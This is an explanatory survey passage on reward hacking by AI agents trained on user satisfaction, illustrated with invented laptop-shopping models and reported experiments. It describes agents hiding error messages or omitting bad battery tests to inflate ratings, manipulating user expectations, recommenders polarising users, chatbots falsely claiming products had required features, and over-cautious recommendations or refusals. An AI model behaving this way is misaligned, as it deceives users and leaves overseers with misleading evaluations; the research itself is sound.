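The same method works for almost any proxy. Mixing the best and worst policies in the right proportion can produce any average score between theirs. Cleaning only the attic has the same true reward as a mixture that cleans the whole house a third of the time, but the same proxy reward as a mixture that cleans it half the time. Any mixture between those two, such as the 40% one, forms a reversed pair with cleaning only the attic. To avoid such pairs, each policy would have to match the same mixture on both rewards, and then the two rewards would rank all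 policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. Their abstract mentions only the constant case. Neither case helps a designer much, because a constant reward gives training no signal and a proxy with exactly the right ranking is as good as the true reward.

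If the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from, such as the robot's eight possible sets of rooms, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, apart from a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identified and excluded. However, the designer may not have chosen that proxy, as the second and fourth rows of the table show. The impossibility result still applies if we consider only policies that are nearly deterministic, or only those that score almost the maximum on the proxy, because those sets are still infinite and varied enough.

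The result for stochastic policies is relevant to language models because they usually choose their words with some randomness. The additive shopping reward gives P, Q and R scores of 1, 1 and 0.8, while the price ratio, treated here as the true reward, gives them 0.70, 1 and −1. If the agent must always recommend the same laptop, the additive reward never ranks a worse laptop above a better one. But an agent that recommends Q nine times in ten and R otherwise averages 0.98 on the additive reward and 0.80 on the true one. An agent that always recommends P gets 1 and 0.70, so it scores higher on the additive reward even though it serves shoppers worse. Removing the randomness would not fix this for an agent with many users, because it could still recommend Q to nine shoppers and R to the tenth.

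This reversal leaves the average shopper 0.10 worse off, but P is still better than buying nothing, which scores 0. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that hackability alone doesn't show whether the resulting behaviour is beneficial or harmful. They call performance detrimental only if it falls below what would have happened without the agent. For a traveller, that baseline might be the laptop they would have bought on their own. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses Laidlaw and colleagues' less strict definition of hacking. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and calls the proxy hackable if maximising it gives a worse true result than that policy. Training that settles on P therefore counts as hacking if the reference agent recommends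 Q nine times in ten, but as an improvement if the reference agent recommends Q only half the time and R otherwise, because that agent's true average is 0.

### Attributes that the reward leaves out

The damage can be much larger when an agent can keep sacrificing things the reward omits to gain more of what it includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world in which a person cares about several attributes, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the agent's reward covers only some of them. They prove that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the agent could score higher by reducing an omitted attribute further and using the freed resources to increase one that the reward includes.

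Suppose an agent configures a custom laptop for a traveller and has nine units of budget to divide between low weight, battery life and repairability. The traveller's utility from each attribute is the square root of the units spent on it, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The reward counts low weight and battery life but omits repairability.

| Units on weight, battery, repairability | Reward | True utility |
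|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 5 | 2.83 | 5.06 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

At first, utility rises with the reward, because the starting design spends more on repairability than the traveller would choose. A developer who checked the results at that stage would conclude that the reward was working. Beyond the even split, each increase in the reward lowers utility, and the final laptop is worse than the starting one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show a similar rise and fall in a model of a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the reward included.

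In the laptop example, the loss is limited because repairability can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to happen when further increases in an attribute bring less and less benefit, or require giving up more and more of the others. Under these conditions, a better optimisation method doesn't help, because any method that fully maximises the incomplete reward leads to the same problem.

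An agent that picks laptops from a catalogue can't make a laptop less repairable. It would choose the least repairable model only if that model was also lighter or had a longer battery life. The theorem assumes that repairability can always be traded for such gains, but in a real store the lightest laptop might be easy to repair. The assumption would become more realistic if many shoppers used agents that ignored repairability, since manufacturers would then have a reason to sacrifice it to make laptops lighter.

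Users can also leave out things they care about. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats the user's prompt as a proxy for what the user intends. A traveller who asks for a light laptop with a good battery may assume, without saying so, that a repair shop can replace the battery. An agent can then meet every stated requirement and still miss what the traveller intended, even if its training reward measured compliance with the request perfectly.

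Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the reward never changes and that optimisation continues indefinitely. They also consider a relaxed setup in which the agent has to leave the omitted attributes as they are. A suitable reward over the remaining attributes can then only lead to improvement. For example, an agent could consider only laptops at least as repairable as the traveller's current one. But someone has to realise that repairability needs protecting, which is hard if nobody thought to include it in the reward.

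Alternatively, the person can keep updating the reward to cover whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond. If the reward ignored weight, a traveller could correct it within a day of receiving the laptop, but poor repairability may not matter until something breaks three years later.

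*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports a criticism by Neth that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that leave attributes out. The paper proves that a proxy sensitive to every attribute can still be catastrophic under some conditions. In its simplest case, an agent controls two railway switches and can leave them in four positions. The agent's values match the humans' exactly for three positions, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains crash, so a sufficiently powerful optimiser will choose the crash.

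The same could happen in a catalogue of 1,000 laptops if a reward model scored 999 of them perfectly and gave its highest score to the worst one. High average accuracy, such as a shopping judge's 82.6% agreement with human experts, can't rule this out. But the proof shows only that such a reward model could pass an accuracy test. It doesn't show how likely training is to produce one, and real errors may well fall on laptops that would never get the highest score.

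### Raters who see only part of the work

Satisfaction scores are also weak because the person giving them sees only some of what the agent did. When the preferences are the designer's, Bowling and colleagues define them over what the designer observes. Two agents whose work looks identical to the designer must then count as equally good, even if one recommended a laptop with a bad battery.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what RLHF learns when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. Their evaluator forms a belief about the rest and chooses between attempts according to how good each one probably was. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, it learns to maximise how good the work looks to the evaluator. The policy that looks best can differ from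 the one that is best, and they define two ways in which such a policy can go wrong.

An agent shows *deceptive inflation* when it makes the evaluator overestimate its work more than the truly best policy would, and looks better than that policy as a result. In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the evaluator reads. If the evaluator tends to take a missing message as a sign of success, RLHF rewards the agent for hiding the error.

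A shopping agent can do the same by omitting information. Suppose one laptop is fully documented and worth 7 to the traveller. A second would be worth 10 with a good battery, but the agent has found a test showing that the battery is poor, which makes the laptop worth only 2. If the agent recommends the second laptop without mentioning the test, a traveller who thinks there is a 75% chance that the battery is good will value it at 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 and rate it above the first. The omission gets the agent a higher rating than recommending the first laptop whenever the traveller puts that chance above 62.5%. A hindsight rating would remove this advantage.

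*Overjustification* means that the agent reduces the evaluator's underestimation of its work but achieves less. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing past work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. A shopping agent might have time either to search widely or to document a narrower search. The wide search finds a laptop worth 9, but the short report leads the traveller to value it at 6. The narrow search finds one worth 7, which the traveller values correctly. Training on ratings favours the narrow search, although every statement in its report is true. A familiar, easily checked laptop has a similar advantage, which could be one reason satisfaction scores would favour caution.

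Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal under RLHF but not truly optimal, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly optimal policy that RLHF would not select. Which failure appears depends partly on how trusting the evaluator is. In their software examples, an evaluator who is not suspicious enough of a silent log encourages the agent to hide errors (deceptive inflation), while one who is too suspicious encourages it to produce long logs that the evaluator would rather not read (overjustification). Telling users to be more sceptical could therefore replace some deceptive inflation with overjustification.

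The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and that the evaluator's choices follow a formula based on expected value. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't choose this way, but they regard the assumption as optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. They also leave out agents that tell the evaluator directly how things turned out, as shopping agents routinely do. One could treat an agent's messages as part of what the evaluator observes, but the result would then depend heavily on how much the evaluator believes them.

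Appearance matches reality when the evaluator knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about it. A traveller who knew that this agent mentions batteries only when they are good would infer from its silence that the battery was not good. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic, but they tested a milder version in which the training method knows what the evaluator sees and believes. In four toy cases where standard RLHF learned the wrong behaviour, the modified method learned the right behaviour in three, though one of those was by luck. In the fourth, the feedback didn't contain enough information to show that hiding errors was wrong.

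### How often hacking happens

None of these theorems shows that a particular training run will harm users. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition requires only that a reversed pair exist somewhere among the possible policies, but a training run reaches few of them, and a reversal between two policies it never reaches doesn't affect the outcome. An RLHF run starts from an existing language model, usually incurs a penalty for moving far from it, and eventually stops.

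The definition also counts harmless reversals, such as a policy that scores badly on the proxy but would have an excellent outcome. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. A policy with a high proxy score and a bad outcome is more worrying, because training searches for high scores.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tests how common the problem is in many small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states. The researchers paired true rewards with proxies at varying distances from them and increased the optimisation pressure step by step. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments. Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues in which deliberately constructed proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.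 Such rates depend heavily on the choice of proxies and environments, so neither figure is an estimate for shopping agents. The 19.3% also includes only runs in which the true reward peaked and then fell, so it would exclude a run in which satisfaction climbed while true utility stayed flat.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop geometrically. Each reward corresponds to a direction in the space of possible behaviours. Training moves in that direction until it reaches the edge of the space, then continues along the edge. If the proxy and the true reward point in nearly the same direction, both keep rising. If the angle between them is too large, training on the proxy eventually leads to a different corner of the space, where the true reward is lower. Stopping early enough avoids the loss, and they derive a rule for when to stop. But for a vague goal, nobody has written down the true reward,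 so the angle is unknown.

A clean result from one run is also weak evidence that a more capable agent would be safe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most known examples of reward hacking are benign. They prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed reward based on outcomes leads to catastrophe when the agent is capable enough, even though random or simple behaviour is safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable results. The catastrophes they study are far more serious than buying a bad laptop, but an agent too weak to find a misleading sales pitch might also look safe until a stronger model replaces it.

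The failure may also be hard to notice. Wang and colleagues observe in their survey of reward hacking that when this happens, large models rarely collapse at the task and instead learn to look good under evaluation. The training run would then look successful to a developer who tracked only satisfaction scores.

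## When a satisfaction score favours the cautious recommendation

One way for an agent to look good under evaluation is to recommend things that rarely disappoint. A small invented model shows when this costs the user something. Suppose a traveller can buy either of two laptops. Laptop A is a familiar mid-range machine that is worth 6 to the traveller for certain. Laptop B is a refurbished high-end machine. It has an 80% chance of working well, which makes it worth 10, and a 20% chance of giving trouble, which makes it worth only 2. Its average value is

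0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4

so B is the better recommendation on average. These numbers are only an illustration and don't describe a real store.

### A thumbs-up with a low bar

Suppose travellers use the laptop for a few months and then give a thumbs-up if it was worth at least 5. A always meets that threshold and scores 1.0, while B meets it 80% of the time and scores 0.8. An agent trained on this score would learn to recommend A, even though it is worth 2.4 less than B on average. If travellers instead demand at least 7, A scores 0 and B still scores 0.8. A scores higher for any threshold above 2 and up to 6, and B scores higher for any above 6 and up to 10.

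The low bar causes trouble because a thumbs-up doesn't record how good a success was. Even if B's good outcome were worth 100, B would still score 0.8. A five-star scale has the same weakness if most people give five stars to anything that works.

The loss is also hard to see. If the agent recommends A to 100 travellers, the developer sees 100 thumbs-up, and the laptops are worth 600 in total. If it recommends B, the developer sees about 80 thumbs-up and 20 complaints, but the laptops are worth about 840. The log doesn't show the 240 lost by recommending A, because people who bought A never learn what B would have been like. An agent that recommends only A also collects no ratings of B, so further training on its own data won't correct the mistake.

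Ratings would change if travellers could see both outcomes. Someone who rated A by comparison with B would give it −4 in the 80% of cases where B would have worked well and +4 in the rest, for an average of −2.4. Researchers can show both outcomes in a simulation, but real travellers usually see only one.

### Disappointment and expectations

Ratings may also depend on what the user expected. Suppose the traveller expects either laptop to be worth 6 and rates it by how far it exceeds or falls short of that, multiplying any shortfall by a number L. If L is 2, a disappointment counts twice as much as a pleasant surprise of the same size. A scores exactly 0, and B's average score is

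0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × L × 4 = 3.2 − 0.8L

A therefore wins only if L is above 4. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses lower values to simulate people who dislike losses. One simulated profile, based on estimates by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, has a value of 2.25, and a deliberately stronger one has 3.00, so B beats A for both.

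These profiles also give rare events extra weight, which favours A. Under Tung and colleagues' full formula, with 6 as the reference point, the strong profile weights B's 20% chance of trouble as if it were about 28%, and its 80% chance of success as if it were about 62%. A then scores higher than B, although B still scores slightly higher under the Tversky–Kahneman profile. Both profiles describe choices between gambles, and the parameter values may be different for star ratings.

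So far the traveller has expected the same from both laptops, but expectations often come from the agent. Suppose the agent describes each laptop honestly, so the traveller expects 6 from A and 8.4 from B. B's good outcome now beats expectations by only 1.6, while its bad outcome falls short by 6.4:

0.8 × 1.6 − 0.2 × L × 6.4 = 1.28 − 1.28L

A now gets the higher satisfaction score whenever disappointments count even slightly more than pleasant surprises (L above 1). This is because an honest description of B raises hopes that B sometimes fails to meet.

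The agent can avoid this penalty by lowering expectations. With L at 2.25, B scores −1.6 after an honest description, but 1.4 if the agent persuades the traveller to expect only 6, and 6.4 if the traveller expects only 2. The laptop is the same each time, so this is reward hacking. The gloomy description could also do harm if it puts the traveller off buying B.

Lowering expectations can make a cautious recommendation score well even with users who start with high standards. A traveller who normally demands a laptop worth 7 won't give A a thumbs-up. But if the agent first warns that most laptops in this price range are unreliable, the traveller may settle for 5, which would raise A's score from 0 to 1.0.

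Recommenders trained on simulated users have learned something similar. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes a media recommender that worked out its users' political leanings, made those users more polarised, and then showed them what they had come to prefer. It did this even though a crude hand-written strategy earned similar rewards. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), simulated users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw, and an agent rewarded for clicks gradually made their tastes more predictable. These agents changed what users liked, while a shopping agent would change what they expect, but in each case the agent gains by altering the standard users judge it by.

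### Why the timing of the rating matters

Suppose the traveller believes whatever the agent claims, so an immediate rating depends only on the agent's description. The table compares honest descriptions of both laptops with a description of A in which the agent promises a 10.

| Rating | Honest about A | Honest about B | A oversold as a 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, expected value | 6 | 8.4 | 10 |
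| Hindsight, actual value | 6 | 8.4 | 6 |
| Hindsight, thumbs-up for 5 or more | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Hindsight, compared with expectations (L = 2.25) | 0 | −1.6 | −9 |

The immediate rating rewards overclaiming, and training experiments with simulated shoppers have produced the same result. Rating in hindsight removes that reward, but only the hindsight rating of actual value favours B. The thumbs-up and the comparison with expectations both favour an honest description of A. A developer who replaced immediate ratings with a thumbs-up after three months might therefore stop the agent from exaggerating but end up with one that makes cautious recommendations.

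If users distrust claims that they can't check, immediate ratings can favour caution too, through the overjustification that Lang and colleagues describe.

### Investment choices by fine-tuned models

No published experiment appears to have trained a shopping agent on satisfaction ratings and then measured whether it became more cautious. The nearest experiment on risk-taking is in *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025; first circulated in 2024), which tests whether training a model to behave well also makes it more cautious with money.

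The main test used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model with few built-in ethical constraints. The researchers fine-tuned it on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, each paired with a bad answer. They also trained versions on only one of those qualities. Every version then answered standard questions about risk 100 times.

In one task, the model has $10 and can bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount. If a winner also keeps the stake, each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average, so a model maximising its expected winnings would bet everything. The original Mistral bet $5.65 on average, and the version trained on all three qualities bet $1.05. When the stakes were ten times larger, the original bet $58.75 on average and the trained version bet nothing.

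Another task is closer to the choice between A and B. The model picks one of six options, numbered from safest to riskiest, and each pays one of two amounts with equal probability. The original model's average choice was 4.05, and option 4 pays 16 or 52, an average of 34. The fine-tuned model's average choice was 2, and option 2 pays 24 or 36, an average of 30. The fine-tuned model gave up about 4 points of average payoff for a smaller spread.

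The fine-tuned model's caution was also hard to undo. When told to love risk, the original model bet $8.16, while the model trained on all three qualities bet nothing. The version trained only for harmlessness bet $9.00 under the same instruction, so not all fine-tuning had this effect.

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a Llama model and a Qwen model. Across these four and Mistral, a 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk. That estimate is based on only five models, and Mistral changed the most. GPT-4o, which already scored above 90% on the ethics questions, barely changed.

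The fine-tuned Mistral model bets zero whatever its instructions, either because it learned to avoid risk or because it
became worse at responding to this kind of question; both may be possible. Fine-tuning cut its accuracy on a sentiment test from 70% to 17%, and left it almost unable to forecast whether companies would raise or cut their investment, although its score on a general intelligence test fell only from 29% to 25%.

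The fine-tuning used examples of good conduct and no user ratings, which is the main limitation in applying the result to satisfaction scores. The result shows that training for one purpose can change a model's attitude to risk as a side effect, but not that users' ratings would push a shopping agent in the same direction.

### Later evidence on models' attitudes to risk

Later studies suggest that the Mistral result was unusually large. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compared two base models with their instruction-tuned versions on a personal finance questionnaire, where higher scores mean more tolerance for risk. After tuning, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 27.76 to 25.64 and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 26.92 to 22.72. All four scores are in the "average" category. The tuned versions also responded more strongly than the base models to prompts asking for bold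 or cautious answers, unlike Mistral after training on all three qualities.

Newer models are often close to neutral about risk. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. They measured caution by the sure amount at which a model switched away from the gamble. This amount rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which counts as neutral on this test. The researchers suggest that newer models increasingly just calculate the average payoff. An agent that did this for the two laptops would choose B.

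Claude Opus 5 was an exception among the leading models, and its successor, Opus 5.5, was so cautious that it refused many of the questions. Some models were also more careful when choosing for other people. Kimi K3 switched at 9.60 tokens when choosing for itself but at 7.76 when choosing for a human, and Opus 5 switched at 9.10 and 7.98. Four of the nine models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol, did not clearly distinguish between recipients.

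Choosing A over B means giving up 29% of B's average value. Judging by their switching points for a human, Kimi would give up about 22% of a gamble's average value and Opus 5 about 20%, so even these models would recommend B. The comparison is rough because the benchmark used even odds and a different spread of outcomes. Larger stakes might also change the answer, since Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of the average for gambles worth $10 and about 24% for gambles worth $10 million.

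Mikaelson and colleagues are unsure why some models are more cautious than others, and their benchmark can't separate the effects of different stages of training. Rewards from a model acting as judge could be one source of caution. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) gives an example in which a judge compared four responses to a harmless request. The best response, which used the files available, earned 2.5. A refusal earned 2.0, more than either of two attempted answers that didn't use the files. The judge had instructions to prefer helpful answers in borderline cases. This is a single example, and the judge wasn't a user, but training on such rewards would make refusal more common.

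### Recommenders that converge on popular items

An agent can also play safe by recommending what nearly everyone likes. Recommender systems have long shown popularity bias, meaning they too often recommend popular items over less popular ones that would suit a particular user better.

In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a reward can cause this kind of narrowing. They trained a small language model to recommend Amazon products, using a reward from a second model that predicted from people's past activity how well an item would suit a given user. Across about 15,750 test users of beauty products, the number of different items that the recommender ranked first for at least one user fell from 1,317 to 837. For sports products, it fell from 840 to 169.

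A developer who checked only accuracy could have missed the change in beauty products, because the share of users whose next item appeared in the top ten fell only from 8.51% to 8.43%. The losses were concentrated among users whose next item was moderately popular. The recommender's success with these users fell by roughly 9% to 56% across the four versions of the experiment.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues split each score into two parts: the item's average score across all users, and how far this user's score differed from that average. Training on the average alone left only 32 different beauty products in first place, while training on the personal part alone left 1,830, with a somewhat lower top-ten rate of 8.13%. When the second model ranked the catalogue itself, it put 3,407 different products first, so the problem also came from training, which had exploited the part of the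 model's score that was the same for every user.

This is the closest available test, but it differs from the two-laptop problem because its reward predicted what people would choose next, not how satisfied they were afterwards. An average score also does not necessarily favour safe items. If A and B were scored by their average value to travellers, B would win. The experiment therefore shows that training can favour broad appeal over personal fit, which is a different failure from avoiding risk.

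Other evidence on popularity bias in language-model recommenders is mixed. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) finds that the bias is still present. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which these recommenders showed less popularity bias than traditional ones. In an example from *Improving Conversational Recommendation* (2025), a conventional system ranked a popular fantasy film first for a user who liked horror, and a language model removed it from the list.

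A language model can also develop the bias without a satisfaction score. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation* (2025) points to two other sources, the recommendation data used for tuning and the associations a model learns in pre-training. So if a shopping agent keeps suggesting the same famous laptop, that alone is weak evidence that its reward is the cause.

### When the user wants caution

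The strength of the case against A depends on what the numbers measure. If 6, 10 and 2 already include everything the traveller cares about, including worry and the nuisance of returning a faulty machine, then B is better on average and caution gives no further reason to choose A. But if they measure only how good the laptop is, a risk-averse traveller might reasonably prefer A.

Economists describe such preferences with a *certainty equivalent*, the sure outcome that a person values as much as a gamble. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, use it to argue that the average reward overstates how satisfied a risk-averse user will be. Under the formula they use, the certainty equivalent of B is

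−(1/b) × ln(0.8e^(−10b) + 0.2e^(−2b))

where b measures how strongly the person dislikes risk. At b = 0.1, B is as good as a sure 7.8, so the traveller should still choose it. At b = 0.5, it is only as good as a sure 5.1, and A is better. The two laptops tie when b is about 0.35.

The same paper shows that training on average reward can make agents take too many risks. In one set of tasks, carrying out an ordinary request was usually harmless, but in 10% of cases a hidden fact made it a violation. Checking first was safer but somewhat reduced the agent's reward. Standard training increased the share of hazardous cases in which the open model Qwen3-8B caused harm from 31.2% to 86.3%. Dong and colleagues reduced the harm by training the agent to be risk-averse. Their argument is strongest for damage that nobody can undo, such as deleted files, and weaker for mistakes that can be reversed, such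 as when a traveller can return a faulty laptop for a refund.

Ignoring risk aversion can also distort what a reward model learns. In Tung and colleagues' simulations of robot navigation, a learner that assumed users cared only about average outcomes chose worse actions for risk-averse users than a learner that modelled their attitude to risk. In the laptop example, if a traveller rejects B, a system might conclude that they dislike powerful machines, when they only disliked the one-in-five chance of trouble. It would then steer them away from reliable powerful laptops.

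Users also differ too much for one level of caution to suit them all. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) compared six models with 100 people on navigation, medical and investment tasks, and found a narrower range of risk attitudes among the models than among the people. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that models also differ in their default attitude to risk when giving investment advice, with Llama fairly cautious and GPT moderately aggressive. A traveller who states no preference could therefore get a riskier or safer recommendation depending on which model runs the agent.

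### Telling respect for a preference from reward hacking

An agent can respect a risk-averse traveller's wishes by recommending A openly, explaining that B is better on average but has a one-in-five chance of trouble, and letting the traveller choose. If informed travellers still choose A, the recommendation serves them. An agent that leaves B out of the list denies them that choice, and a high rating for A afterwards can't show which option they would have picked.

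The agent's advice should also change with the user. Financial advisers distinguish willingness to take risks from capacity to bear a loss, and *One Size Fits None* (2026) finds that language models giving investment advice focus almost entirely on willingness. For a laptop, someone who owns a spare has more capacity for risk than a student who can't afford a replacement. In one of Mikaelson and colleagues' examples, Opus 5 made better use of this distinction. It chose a certain 6% return for a teachers' pension fund over an even chance of 12% or 2%, and explained that the teachers could absorb little of a shortfall. Such explanations may not reveal what drove the choice.

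Following a stated preference closely isn't enough either, because people give different answers on different days. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) cites a finding that a language model's advice responds about three times as strongly to declared risk tolerance as human advisers' does, so a careless answer can cause a large change in the recommendation. In a scripted test, asking the client to clarify removed nearly all of the change in advice caused by an answer the client then corrected, and the advice still responded to real changes of mind. Simply asking more questions did more to make the advice cautious than to make it stable.

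Another test is to make B safer and see when the agent switches. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) measures risk aversion by how large the difference in average value must be to override a preference for certainty. In the laptop model, even the very cautious traveller with b = 0.5 should prefer B once its chance of trouble falls below about 12%. But an agent that maximises thumbs-up with the bar at 5 should be more cautious than most users would want. It should still recommend A when B's chance of trouble is only 1%, because A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.99.

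A direct experiment could vary the traveller and the scoring rule separately. If the agent recommends A to cautious travellers and B to bold ones under either rule, it is probably responding to their preferences. If it recommends A to everyone when trained with a bar of 5, but B to the same people when trained with a bar of 7, the scoring rule caused the caution.

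## Training experiments that measured satisfaction and outcomes separately

Researchers have trained language models to please users or win customers, and separately recorded what the users got or whether the model told them the truth. These experiments have tested overclaiming but not yet caution. The most complete study is RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), by Liang and colleagues, which is also the source of the price-ratio utility. It compares training on immediate ratings with training on hindsight ratings, which are given after a simulated outcome.

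### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues distinguish two estimates of how well a user will do after a conversation:

foresight value = expected utility, if the world is as the user now believes

hindsight value = expected utility, if the world is as a separate model predicts

The separate model, called a world model, makes its prediction without access to the conversation. If a traveller needs a laptop that charges over USB-C and the only one in the shop doesn't, buying it scores −1 on the price-ratio scale and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable laptop at the lowest price would score 1.

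| What the agent says about USB-C | What the traveller does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has it (false) | Buys, 95% sure that it does | 0.90 | −1 |
| It doesn't have it (true) | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Training on foresight value rewards the false answer, whereas training on hindsight value rewards the true one. The agent's words can change the hindsight value only by changing what the traveller buys, which is what advice is meant to do. This holds even if the world model is inaccurate. If it wrongly gave the laptop a 30% chance of having USB-C charging, the hindsight value of buying would be −0.4 instead of −1, but nothing the agent said could raise that 30%.

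Liang and colleagues also work out how much a rating gains from waiting. If the user discounts each period's value by a factor γ and rates the advice after N periods, a comparison between two ways of advising is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest value per period − lowest value per period) / (1 − γ)

Suppose a laptop gives the traveller between 0 and 1 unit of value each month, and γ is 0.9, so it could be worth at most 10. The possible error is 9 with no hindsight, 2.5 after a year and 0.2 after three years. The result assumes the rating reflects the true value of everything so far. It doesn't cover a better laptop the traveller never heard about.

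### The simulated shops

Each simulated shop offered three options from one of ten categories, such as TVs or laptops. Each option had a price and eight features, each with a desirable value, an undesirable value or no stated value. Only the chatbot could read the whole product table, and in some versions the customer couldn't see the prices. Each customer had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and some also wanted the lowest price. Liang and colleagues built similar tasks for recommending restaurants and online courses.

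The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models from 2023 and 2024. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer who talked to the chatbots of two rival shops and chose the one with the more satisfactory service. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each task and used them to train the chatbots in two ways. PPO, the standard method for RLHF, uses a reward model, while DPO adjusts the chatbot directly to favour the preferred conversations.

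The customer compared the shops at one of three points:

- **Immediate feedback:** straight after the conversations.
- **Partial hindsight:** after choosing a product and learning whether it met the requirement.
- **Oracle hindsight:** after seeing the full information about the products.

The rest of the procedure stayed the same, so the timing and content of the feedback explain any difference in the results. The paper calls the immediate version RLHF, although a language model supplied the feedback.

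### Ratings rose while utility fell

As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction climbed and true utility fell. The final results for Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1, were:

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
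| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their one requirement. Most of them still gave five stars. The rating instructions reserved the lowest mark for chatbots that gave misleading or incorrect information, but customers had no way to detect these errors.

In one conversation, a customer needed a TV with 8K resolution, but none of the three sets had it. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said two did, while the one trained with partial hindsight said none did. In another, the shop had 8K sets for $1,860 and $1,438, and a $1,010 set with no stated resolution. The immediate-feedback chatbot recommended the $1,010 set as the cheapest with 8K, and the customer bought it. The partial-hindsight chatbot correctly recommended the $1,438 set.

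PPO produced much lower utility than DPO, although satisfaction was almost the same. One likely reason is that PPO tries out new answers during training, so it can find exaggerations that are missing from the collected comparisons. Satisfaction was already close to its maximum, so the score barely reflected the extra harm.

Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern, including in the restaurant and course tasks. Hindsight also still helped when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, in place of the 70B model, and utility after PPO was still positive, at 0.12.

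A chatbot trained with partial hindsight could still mislead customers without their finding out. In one published example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had suitable models for $950 and $770. The chatbot said that only the $950 model qualified. The customer bought it and learned that it met the requirement, but never learned about the cheaper one. The purchase scores 0.81 on the price ratio ($770/$950), but the customer knows of no reason to complain.

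### Two hundred people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to try two versions of Llama-3-8B, trained by DPO on simulated feedback. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used the version trained on immediate feedback and ten used the one trained with partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked about the feature or the price, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot, found out whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, as a measure of regret.

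| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have found the two chatbots about equally good. Across individual purchases, immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but there was no significant correlation for the other.

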